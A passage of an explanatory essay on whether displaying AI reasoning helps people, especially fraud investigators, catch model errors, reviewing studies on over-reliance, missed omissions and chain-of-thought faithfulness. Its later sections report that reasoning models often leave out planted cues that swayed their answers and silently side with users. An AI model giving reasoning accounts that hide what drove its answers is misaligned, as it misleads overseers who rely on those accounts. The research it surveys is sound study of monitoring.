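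A case file contains both kinds of question. An investigator can use the bank records to settle the factual question of whether each of the caterer's deposits was below $10,000. But the case depends on whether the pattern looks deliberate, which is a matter of judgement. If investigators behave like the screeners, the model's reasoning will influence them most where they are least able to check it.

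Screeners who clicked around more when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds were also more likely to overrule it, especially when the recommendation came with a rationale. The extra clicks could be a result of doubt, since someone who already doubts a recommendation will naturally look for reasons to reject it. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that close engagement protects people from over-reliance.

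### Feeling helped

Reasoning could still be useful if it made people more aware of their own mistakes. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect and didn't find it. They gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and required them to consult an AI at least once on each problem. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third read the full trace and could then press a button to see the answer. The models were right on five of the ten problems.

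| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |

Summaries had no clear effect on performance or overestimation, though people who saw them trusted the model slightly more and enjoyed using it more. People who read full traces overrated themselves the most, because they did worse than the other two groups but still gave themselves about the same score, eight out of ten.

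The drop in performance may be due to this particular model and display rather than to full traces in general. The other groups used GPT-5, but the full trace group had to use gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model with visible traces. The researchers chose problems on which both models did equally well, but the smaller one may still write less readable traces. The button also meant that some participants could have gone without an answer that others saw automatically. The result for summaries is more secure because the summary and answer-only groups both used GPT-5.

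Palod and colleagues found a similar problem in their entrance exam experiment. When participants said a trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but their verdict was right in only 55.8% of cases. When they said the trace was unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and their verdict was right in 66.7% of cases. Confusing traces more often accompanied wrong answers, so finding a trace unhelpful was a useful sign that the answer was wrong, while finding one helpful was a much weaker sign that it was right.

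These results are a reason to be cautious about testimonials. A detective may sincerely report that reading a model's reasoning improves their judgement, but participants in these experiments were poor at telling whether it did. To find out, an agency has to compare decisions made with and without the reasoning, ideally on closed cases where later evidence settled what happened.

### Making the check cheaper

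The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. They propose that people check an output only when checking seems worth the effort. If they are right, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. When following the explanation is as hard as solving the problem, people have no new reason to check, and many will accept the suggestion.

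The researchers used mazes to vary both kinds of effort. Participants had to pick the true exit out of four, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. The mazes came in three sizes, from a 10-by-10 grid that can be solved at a glance to a 50-by-50 grid that is slow to solve. Some participants saw the AI's suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so they could catch the mistake by looking carefully.

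The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the large mazes but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. The theory predicts this for the small mazes, because people could easily solve them unaided. Other participants got the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on). This didn't reduce over-reliance in mazes of any size, because following the directions square by square took about as much effort as solving the maze. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

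The researchers also tried a version in which the path changed colour where it crossed a wall, and over-reliance dropped to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, but it shows that people don't simply follow a machine's advice when its mistake is easy to see.

How much of this carries over to casework depends on whether a reasoning chain is more like the highlighted path or the written directions, and it mostly seems closer to the directions. An investigator has to check each sentence against the matching document, and a false sentence looks just like a true one. Checking the claim that the recipient of the caterer's wire has no trading history means searching a company register, perhaps a foreign one. Errors were also easier to find in the mazes than in a case file, because every wrong path had to cross a wall somewhere, whereas nothing in a chain's text shows where it has left out the oven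 invoice.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos notes that developers have few kinds of explanation that take substantially less work to verify than doing the task by hand, and suggests that they may need to build more.

### Do the results conflict?

Seeing the reasoning increased people's agreement with wrong answers in one experiment, left it unchanged in another and reduced it in a third. Differences in how participants could have caught a mistake explain much of this apparent conflict.

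| Experiment | How a reader could catch a mistake | Effect of showing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighted path | Look for a crossed wall | Less over-reliance in large mazes |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, written directions | Trace every step by hand | No clear change |
| Lane and colleagues, objective criteria | Look up the fact in the proposal | No clear change |
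| Lane and colleagues, subjective criteria | Rely on one's own opinion | More agreement |
| Kim and colleagues, no sources | Notice a contradiction or already know the answer | More agreement with right and wrong answers |
| Palod and colleagues, raw trace | Follow the science as far as school took one | More agreement with right answers only |
| Chen and colleagues, private score | Use the score the model lacked | More agreement, smaller gain in accuracy |

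When people have no practical way to check, seeing the reasoning mostly seems to make them agree with the model more. This helps only if the model is the better judge. In the hiring experiment, the model was the better judge while both had the same two scores, and extra agreement slightly improved decisions. Once people also had the third score, they were the better judges and extra agreement held them back.

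Increased agreement with the model is a better argument for showing reasoning than it may seem. If the shifts that Kim and colleagues measured held for a model that is right in 85 of 100 cases, explanations would lead people to accept about nine more right answers and less than one more wrong answer. Today's models are much more accurate on many tasks than those in the experiments, so extra agreement may often be helpful.

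A note saying that the model is usually right might also raise investigators' agreement with it, and would take less reading. But agencies keep an investigator in the process to catch the model's errors, and the note wouldn't help with that. In ambiguous cases, there is also no reliable figure for how often the model is right.

The effort of checking does not explain everything either. In the hiring experiment, the decisive third score was already on the screen, yet people who read the reasoning still made less use of it. Perhaps an argument about education and experience keeps the reader's attention on those two factors. If so, making each step easier to verify would not solve the problem, since every step could pass the check and the reader could still neglect the third score.

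Full traces seemed to help people judge exam answers but to hurt people solving logic problems. The tasks differed, and judging someone else's solution may be easier than picking one of five answers while reading a long trace. The models also differed, and the exam experiment was small, so these conflicting results do not justify a firm view on whether investigators should see raw traces.

### Do professionals resist bad advice?

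Almost everyone in these experiments was a lay person, and investigators might do better. Chen and colleagues point out that experts may have more confidence in their own knowledge, but may also find it harder to dismiss an argument written in the authoritative language of their field. About six in ten of Chen and colleagues' participants had some hiring experience, but it can't have helped much because the scores were artificial.

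In the MIT Solve experiment, experts and non-experts responded to rationales in the same way. The "experts" were people connected with the organisation, such as employees, sponsors or reviewers, and not necessarily specialists in health. Familiarity with the process therefore did not protect people, but the experiment did not test whether deep knowledge of the subject would.

Medicine offers better tests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

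| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These results are compared with accuracy under right suggestions, not with unaided work, so some of each drop reflects help from the right suggestions. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, in which 223 health professionals made less accurate diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with none. It also reports that juniors and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong output.

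The radiologists saw a suggested category without any reasoning. There is less evidence on whether reasoning would have helped them. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, studies of physicians and language models have mainly assessed whether the model's diagnosis was correct and neglected the influence of its explanations.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* examined this question using real hospital admission records of patients with rare blood diseases. Physicians attempted each diagnosis repeatedly as they received more of a language model's output. When the model's response was biased, their second answers often failed to improve or got worse. Also seeing the model's chain of thought and analysis on the third attempt did not reduce this effect.

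The size of that effect is very uncertain. The estimated odds ratio on the second attempt was about 46, but the data are compatible with anything from about 6 to nearly 6,000. The physicians tended to rate biased responses poorly. Many seem to have sensed that something was wrong with the output but been unable to reach a better diagnosis, perhaps because most doctors rarely see these diseases.

These doctors are the closest available comparison to working investigators, but their results probably overstate how well investigators would do. Radiologists often learn from a biopsy or a later scan whether a rating was right, and years of such corrections may have given the most experienced group its advantage. Fraud investigators can spend just as long in the job and learn the truth about far fewer cases.

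## Which errors in the reasoning do readers miss?

An investigator who never learns how a case turned out can still reject a bad chain of reasoning by finding a flaw in it, but people miss some kinds of flaw more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in sound chains and asked 800 people whether they saw anything wrong. About two thirds noticed a contradiction or an invented detail, but only about four in ten noticed that something was missing.

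### Planting the errors

The study used 400 everyday moral situations from an existing test set. Each has a picture, a short description and a label recording whether annotators found the behaviour acceptable. As with ambiguous cases, reasonable people can disagree about these situations.

For each situation, the researchers prepared one chain that ended in the labelled verdict and one that ended in the opposite verdict. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the chains. Another model and two human reviewers then checked that they were complete, consistent and true to the picture and text. Some chains stayed clean. In the others, the researchers made a single change to create one of three errors:

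- **Omission:** they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- **Contradiction:** they rewrote a sentence so that it clashed with an earlier step.
- **Hallucination:** they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text.

In the catering case, the claim that the wire's recipient has no trading history (S3) is a hallucination, and the missing oven invoice is an omission.

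The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each saw one chain and answered three questions in a fixed order: whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. They gave the last two answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Chain | Readers who flagged an error | Agreement | Trust | Sensitivity (d′) |
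|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 | 1.4 |

### Telling flawed chains from sound ones

The share of errors that readers flagged is not enough to judge them by, because someone who flagged every chain would catch every error and be no help at all. Signal detection, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell flawed chains from sound ones from a general readiness to complain. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of flawed chains that readers flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean chains that they flag by mistake. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

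d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. If readers flag flawed and clean chains equally often, d′ is 0. For omissions, z(39.4%) is −0.27 and z(15.5%) is −1.02, which gives a d′ of about 0.75.

Park and colleagues did not compute d′, so the last column of the table is a new calculation from their pooled rates. Because each person judged only one chain, the values describe the group better than they describe any individual reader. The formula also assumes that readers' impressions of clean and flawed chains follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, readers comparing a clean chain with a flawed one would pick out the flawed one about 70% of the time if the flaw was an omission and about 86% if it was a contradiction, compared with 50% by guessing.

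When an investigator reads a chain and finds nothing wrong, that is more reassuring about contradictions than about omissions. Suppose one chain in five contains an omission. If a reader with these hit and false-alarm rates raises no objection, the chance of an omission falls only from 20% to about 15%. For contradictions at the same starting rate, the chance of one would fall to about 8%.

Readers may be somewhat better at spotting omissions than this. The question was about "a factual or logical error", and a person who noticed a missing step might not have counted it as either. Park and colleagues also suggest that some readers took the missing step as too obvious to need stating. (AI models given the same task also did worst on omissions, and found many more when the question defined the term.)

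Omissions were also the most common error in unaltered chains that the researchers collected from six models, appearing in roughly 56–68% of them, according to the paper. That range is hard to reconcile with a smaller check in the same paper, where only 23% of GPT-5.2's chains contained any of the three errors, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

How well these results apply to casework depends on the type of error. Participants had to check the reasoning against only one picture and a sentence or two. To catch S3, an investigator has to establish that nothing in the whole file concerns the recipient's history, so the 66.3% for hallucinations is probably too high for a long file. The result for contradictions should apply better, because both conflicting statements are in the chain, however long the file is.

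### Agreeing with the verdict

The more people agreed with a verdict, the less likely they were to flag an error, though the correlation was weak (−0.29). The correlation between trust and flagging was stronger (−0.45). People who missed the error in a flawed reasoning chain rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12 on average, about the same as readers of chains without errors. People who flagged the error averaged 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust.

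In 27.5% of the omission cases, the reader missed the error and also reported high agreement or trust. This was about twice the rate for the other two errors. (A breakdown in the paper's appendix gives even higher figures for omissions, 35–42%.)

These correlations do not show that agreement makes people careless, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Participants answered the question about errors first, so noticing a flaw could have lowered their agreement with the verdict.

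The comparison between verdicts is better evidence because the researchers chose which verdict each participant saw. Participants mostly agreed with the original annotators. For clean chains, their average agreement was 5.86 with verdicts that matched the label and 2.54 with verdicts that did not.

| Chain | Flagged, verdict matches label | Flagged, verdict opposes label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
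| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

Readers flagged more errors of every kind when the verdict opposed the label, but they also flagged far more clean chains. Applying the same formula to these rates gives a d′ for omissions of about 1.3 when the verdict matched the label and 0.6 when it did not. The first figure is uncertain because 4% is only about four people. Still, an opposing verdict seems to have made readers more willing to say that something was wrong, with no sign that it made them better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

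Some of those complaints about clean chains may have been fair. A coherent defence of behaviour that most people condemn probably has a weak step somewhere, even if it contains none of the three planted errors. The chains for opposite verdicts also had to differ in content, so the experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of the argument.

An investigator who already suspects the caterer is much like a reader who likes the verdict. If the result carries over, that investigator will miss more errors of every kind in a chain of reasoning that ends in "laundering". A colleague who thinks the caterer is honest will object more often, but those objections are weaker evidence that the chain is flawed.

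### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", while confident ones used phrases such as "clearly" and "without doubt". Readers flagged an error in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. They assigned the tone at random, so the wording caused the difference. Tone had no clear effect on agreement or trust.

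It is less certain that confident wording hides errors. The three rates for tone average about 46%, but readers flagged about 58% of the flawed chains, so the rates for tone evidently include clean chains too. Confident wording may partly have made readers less likely to flag any chain, flawed or clean. But the drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that it also made readers miss some real errors.

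In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct signal. They gave 68 people on Prolific six factual questions each, with a model's answer and a rationale that was either correct or flawed. Some rationales ended with a sentence saying the model felt certain or hesitant about its thinking. People accepted 96% of answers when the sentence expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence and 84% when it expressed hesitation. Every participant saw all three versions, and the sentence was unrelated to whether the rationale was correct, so this effect is also causal.

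People also accepted 94% of answers with correct rationales and 86% with flawed ones. The second figure probably doesn't show over-reliance. The researchers paired a single answer to each question with both rationales, so the answers seem to have been right throughout. In the paper's example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed rationale places Miami in California but also on the Atlantic, and still reaches the right answer, that it is not on the West Coast. People were relying on the model appropriately when they accepted these answers, and under-relying on it when they rejected 14% of those with flawed rationales.

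Likewise, the caterer may be laundering money even though S3 has no basis in the file.

Several participants in Sun and colleagues' study said they read the rationales to check the model's logic, and one said a rationale showed whether the answer was "hiding any context". Park and colleagues' results suggest that readers do this kind of check worst.

### Checking in real conversations

In these experiments, the researchers asked people directly to judge what they had read, but ordinary users get no such prompt. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users responded in real conversations with ChatGPT and three other chatbots between 2023 and 2025. They found 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it. Users asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer in 28.7%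 of these exchanges, and carried on without doing either in the rest.

Users questioned at least 71% of the answers in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, so, given the average, they must have questioned very few in many others.

The figure is not an estimate for investigators. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and few would have involved anything like judging a suspect. Biswas and Lin also could not see whether users checked an answer elsewhere. An AI model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

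Users who question an answer often put the question to the system that produced it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people complete tasks with a chatbot instructed to make plausible errors and defend them. In a ranking task, one small group paused for a long time and then asked the chatbot a question, but still accepted its wrong answers. In the other tasks, people who read the material carefully before turning to the chatbot tended to keep fewer of its errors. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply do both.

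The answers also gave users few sources to check. Biswas and Lin's software detected references to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of answers, though a small audit suggests about a third of these detections were wrong. Only 1.33% of answers contained a web address. An investigator who reads that a pattern is suspicious according to "official guidance" will often have to find that guidance without help.

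### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people short puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. On most puzzles, participants with access to AI could choose to consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale either way.

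In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to an AI solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, although they opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles. When they opened it and got a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

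Across all three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They overrode it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong the remaining 7.1%.

"Surrender" is a strong word, because the researchers recorded only whether people adopted the AI's answer. Someone who read the rationale closely and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading. Many people would also have reached the tempting answer alone, since those without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy is better evidence of harm than the 73.2%, because it compares people with and without access to the AI.

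An investigator's first impression can have the same effect as the tempting answer. Nine deposits of $9,000 look at first like deliberate splitting, and if the model's reasoning supports that impression, the investigator has little reason to look further.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Because the experiment combined payment and feedback, it can't separate their effects. If feedback was the main cause, investigators may not see the same improvement in ambiguous cases, which offer no equivalent feedback.

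The puzzles have little in common with a case file, and each has a provably correct solution. In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration of cognitive surrender, not a full account of how people use AI. Shaw also says that adopting an AI's answer can be sensible, as the 71.0% shows.

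### Omissions in a case file

An investigator has to do different work to find each kind of error:

| Error | Example from the catering case | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A later step puts the deposits above $10,000 | Reread the chain |
| Hallucination | The recipient has no trading history (S3) | Search the file for that fact |
| Omission | Nothing about the oven invoice (E3) or the festival note (E4) | Go through the file and ask what the chain leaves out |

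The first two searches start from a sentence in the chain, but a reader looking for an omission has to start from the file, which takes longer the more the file contains. Four items are quick to check, but with 3,000 pages of bank records, the investigator has to do the reading they wanted the model to do. Comparing the chain with the model's input also won't reveal that the invoice is missing if the investigator never gave it to the model or the bank never obtained it.

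Omissions are particularly dangerous in a chain that ends in suspicion, because the missing item is often the innocent explanation. The argument depends on the suspicious facts, but it can read just as well, or better, without an invoice or a note about festivals. If someone removed S3 from the catering chain, the two items that favour the caterer would be missing, but every remaining factual statement would be true, and an investigator who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

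None of these experiments tested omissions of this kind. Park and colleagues removed a sentence that the verdict depended on, which left a gap in the argument that an attentive reader could notice. Omitting the oven invoice leaves no such gap, because the case for laundering never depended on it. About 60% of readers missed the omissions in the experiment, and readers may therefore miss omitted exculpatory evidence even more often. An investigator who has already read the whole file is more likely to notice the omission, since they may remember the invoice.

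The same problem can favour a guilty customer. A chain that recommends closing the case might describe the invoice and the festivals but omit that all nine deposits were exactly $9,000. This mistake may be harder to discover later, because nobody has a reason to reopen a closed case. After a wrong escalation, the caterer has a reason to produce the invoice, if anyone asks.

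## Does the displayed reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A chain can also omit an influence that isn't evidence, such as a remark in the prompt that made the model more likely to give one answer. Comparing the chain with the case file won't reveal the omission, so researchers deliberately add an influence and check whether the chain mentions it.

### Planting a cue

The test has four steps:

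1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding only a cue that points to a different answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Count how many of the chains in those cases mention the cue.

If 200 answers switch and the reasoning for 50 of them mentions the cue, the faithfulness rate is 25%. Cases where the cue didn't change the answer don't count, because there was no influence to mention.

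The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which the researchers reordered the answer options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter when it was wrong. In their chains of thought, the models argued for the wrong answer in detail and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

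Those models had not been trained to reason, but Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to two that had. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The unfaithful chains also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so an investigator should not assume that longer reasoning is more faithful.

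### Results for newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers. Overall, 69.7% of the chains acknowledged the cue, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

Much of the apparent large improvement over 2025 may come from differences in the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young used more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the hosted model may have changed between the two studies. Comparisons within Young's study are more reliable, and in these, newer models do seem to disclose more. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B (68.3%) scored higher than its predecessor, QwQ-32B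 (56.3%).

The kind of cue mattered at least as much. Young scored the chains in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the cue to reach its answer. In the other, a search for telltale words settled the clear cases, and a panel of models judged the rest.

| Cue | Acknowledged, Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
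| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two results for the professor differ widely because they depend on how acknowledgement is defined. Nearly every chain mentioned the professor, but in Claude's judgement only about half presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A model can mention that an expert favours B, then appear to work the problem out independently and arrive at B. The gap between cues was especially large for Qwen3.5-27B, which Claude judged to have acknowledged the grader cue 96.4% of the time and the professor only 24.2%.

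An investigator's stated suspicion is more like the professor's opinion than a leaked answer key. It comes from someone with some authority and is not improper, so the model has no obvious reason to mention it.

Investigators also often see less than Young's judges did. A cruder word search found references to the cue in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Someone who reads only the answer and its rationale would miss most of the disclosures these models make. Neither Young nor Gema and colleagues, whose study comes next, tested the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so their figures may not apply to products that use those models.

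Quiz questions also differ greatly from casework, because each has a right answer that the cue contradicts. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) came closer to casework by asking for opinions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They gave 15 downloadable models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, information about the user's outlook, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. This information was either in the user's message or in a document that a software tool had apparently fetched.

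Gema and colleagues then looked for answers that sided with the user although the trace recorded no decision to do so. Every model's traces recorded the decision less often when the preference was implied than when it was stated, and less often when it came through the tool than when it came in the user's message. The share of answers that sided with the user without a recorded decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for the tool than for the user's message.

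Some of these answers would have agreed with the user anyway, since each question had only two sides. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only questions where the model took no firm position without the cue, but their results probably still overstate the cue's influence somewhat. The difference between the tool and the message is more reliable because the cue was worded identically in both.

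A bank's model might likewise receive a colleague's old case note calling the caterer "one to watch". If the preference results carry over to suspicions, the note could influence the verdict, and the model could be even less likely to mention it than a remark in the prompt. Telling the model to attribute its information to sources does not reliably prevent this. In the experiment, such an instruction narrowed the difference in silent influence between the tool and the user's message on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because silent influence from the user's message became more common.

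### Deleting a sentence

Planted cues reveal whether a chain leaves out something important. Levy and colleagues asked whether people can tell how the sentences that *are* in the trace depend on one another. They treated each sentence as a step and defined dependence by deletion. Step *c* influences a later step *t* if deleting *c*, and keeping everything else before *t*, changes the meaning of the *t* that the model then writes. In symbols:

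c → t if and only if M(q, all steps before t) ≉ M(q, all steps before t except c)

Here *q* is the question, M(…) is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The definition skips the sentence immediately before *t* because the model may write that sentence again if it is removed.

The researchers applied this to traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school arithmetic problems. They removed random variation from the models' output, so any change in a sentence had to come from the deletion. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only clear cases of change or no change.

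The researchers then gave 50 questions to 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Each question showed a reasoning trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. Participants also saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing.

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the problem asks for his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four candidates, slightly shortened, are:

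- **A:** Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?
- **B:** He runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 m.
- **C:** Hmm, let me break this down step by step.
- **D:** First, let's understand the components here.

The correct answer is C, although B seems the natural choice because it contains the 60 metres. When C is deleted, the model no longer restates the length of a sprint and instead turns to what it should find first. Deleting B doesn't cause this change, presumably because the model can still get the distance from the problem itself.

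Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody got half the questions right, and neither a scientific background nor frequent use of AI helped. They were not careless, as they spent an average of 52 seconds on each question. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed on an answer, the popular choice was right only 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%.)

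Results also differed by model, at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B result is below chance, which suggests that the model's traces led readers towards the wrong sentences.

### What the deletion test leaves open

A change in the next sentence need not change the conclusion. The model would presumably still have found that James runs 540 metres. The low score therefore doesn't mean that people misunderstand 71% of a model's reasoning.

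In another question, the model has worked out that 16 glasses cost $64, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" The sentence that influenced it is the opening, "Okay, let's see". Without that opening, the model skips the self-check and states the total cost. Most participants instead chose the sentence that calculates the discounted price of a glass. That calculation did not trigger the self-check, but the $64 does depend on it.

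Deletion can also overstate or understate how much a sentence mattered. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a sentence leaves a text the model would rarely have written itself, so its next sentence may change because the text is odd rather than because the missing sentence mattered. A model that can reach a result in several ways may also continue unchanged without a sentence that it did use.

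Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoided deletion and measured the effect on the final answer. They stopped a chain after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. A step's importance is the change in that share:

importance of a step = share reaching the answer with the step − share reaching it without the step yet written

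In one geometry problem, a sentence expressing doubt about the position of a point led the model to a sign error, which raised the share from about 52% to 94%. A similar earlier sentence, expressing doubt about the model's setup of the problem, had no effect.

Answers to easy problems were less likely to contain any important step than answers to hard ones. The easy problems included the school arithmetic collection that Levy and colleagues used, so their participants may have been looking for structure in reasoning that the model hardly needed. Harder problems would be a fairer test of whether people can follow a trace.

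But the wider conclusion that reading a trace is a poor way to find out what mattered does not depend on easy problems or deletion. Du and colleagues asked other models to pick out the important steps from the text of reasoning chains. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the measurements allowed. Trained judges reached roughly half that maximum on chains with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on chains with right ones. The judges were all models, and the chains came from small models solving mathematics problems. Nobody has run the equivalent test with investigators reading about a case.

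Du and colleagues also tested a task closer to judging conduct. They gave a small Qwen model 100 personal stories in which readers had strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong, and asked for its verdict. The model sided with the author in 37% of the stories without a cue, and in 95% with a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong. The share of answers with at least one important reasoning step fell from 58% to 15%. In most cases, the cue had practically settled the verdict before the model wrote any reasoning, and even a sentence that mentioned the cue made no difference. Larger models might resist such a cue better, but their reasoning would be just as easy to mistake for deliberation.

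### Do traces explain anything?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not an explanation of the model's answer unless someone has verified it by other means. They hold that a faithful chain must identify every factor that was important in causing the answer and correctly describe how those factors combined. Real chains often fail to do this. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later uses 13 without comment, so a computation not shown in the chain must have supplied the correct number.

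Researchers also traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. Barez and colleagues argue that such mismatches are likely to persist because a model computes many things in parallel, while a chain of thought presents one sequence of steps.

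Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the planted-cue test mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning, since any readable account has to leave something out. When they had models write 16 chains of thought instead of one, the chance that at least one chain mentioned the professor rose to about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for two others. Extra attempts hardly helped for cues hidden in data or formatting.

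They also took reasoning chains that a cue had influenced but that never mentioned it, and attached them to the original question without the cue. The model became more likely to give the cued answer. So the chains carried part of the cue's influence, rather than only justifying an answer the model had already reached. The models were small and had no special reasoning training, so current models may behave differently.

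This is a fair defence of chains as objects of study, but it's little comfort to an investigator. It means a suspicion can affect which facts the argument includes or omits without ever being stated. A colleague who reads only the chain could then pick up the bias from it, as the model did.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) offers a stronger defence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems they could not solve and clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles that the models could decode only by writing out their working. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found at most three in which the model plausibly neither showed that working nor mentioned the clue. A separate model that read only the problem, the chain of thought and the answer detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4% of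 those that did not.

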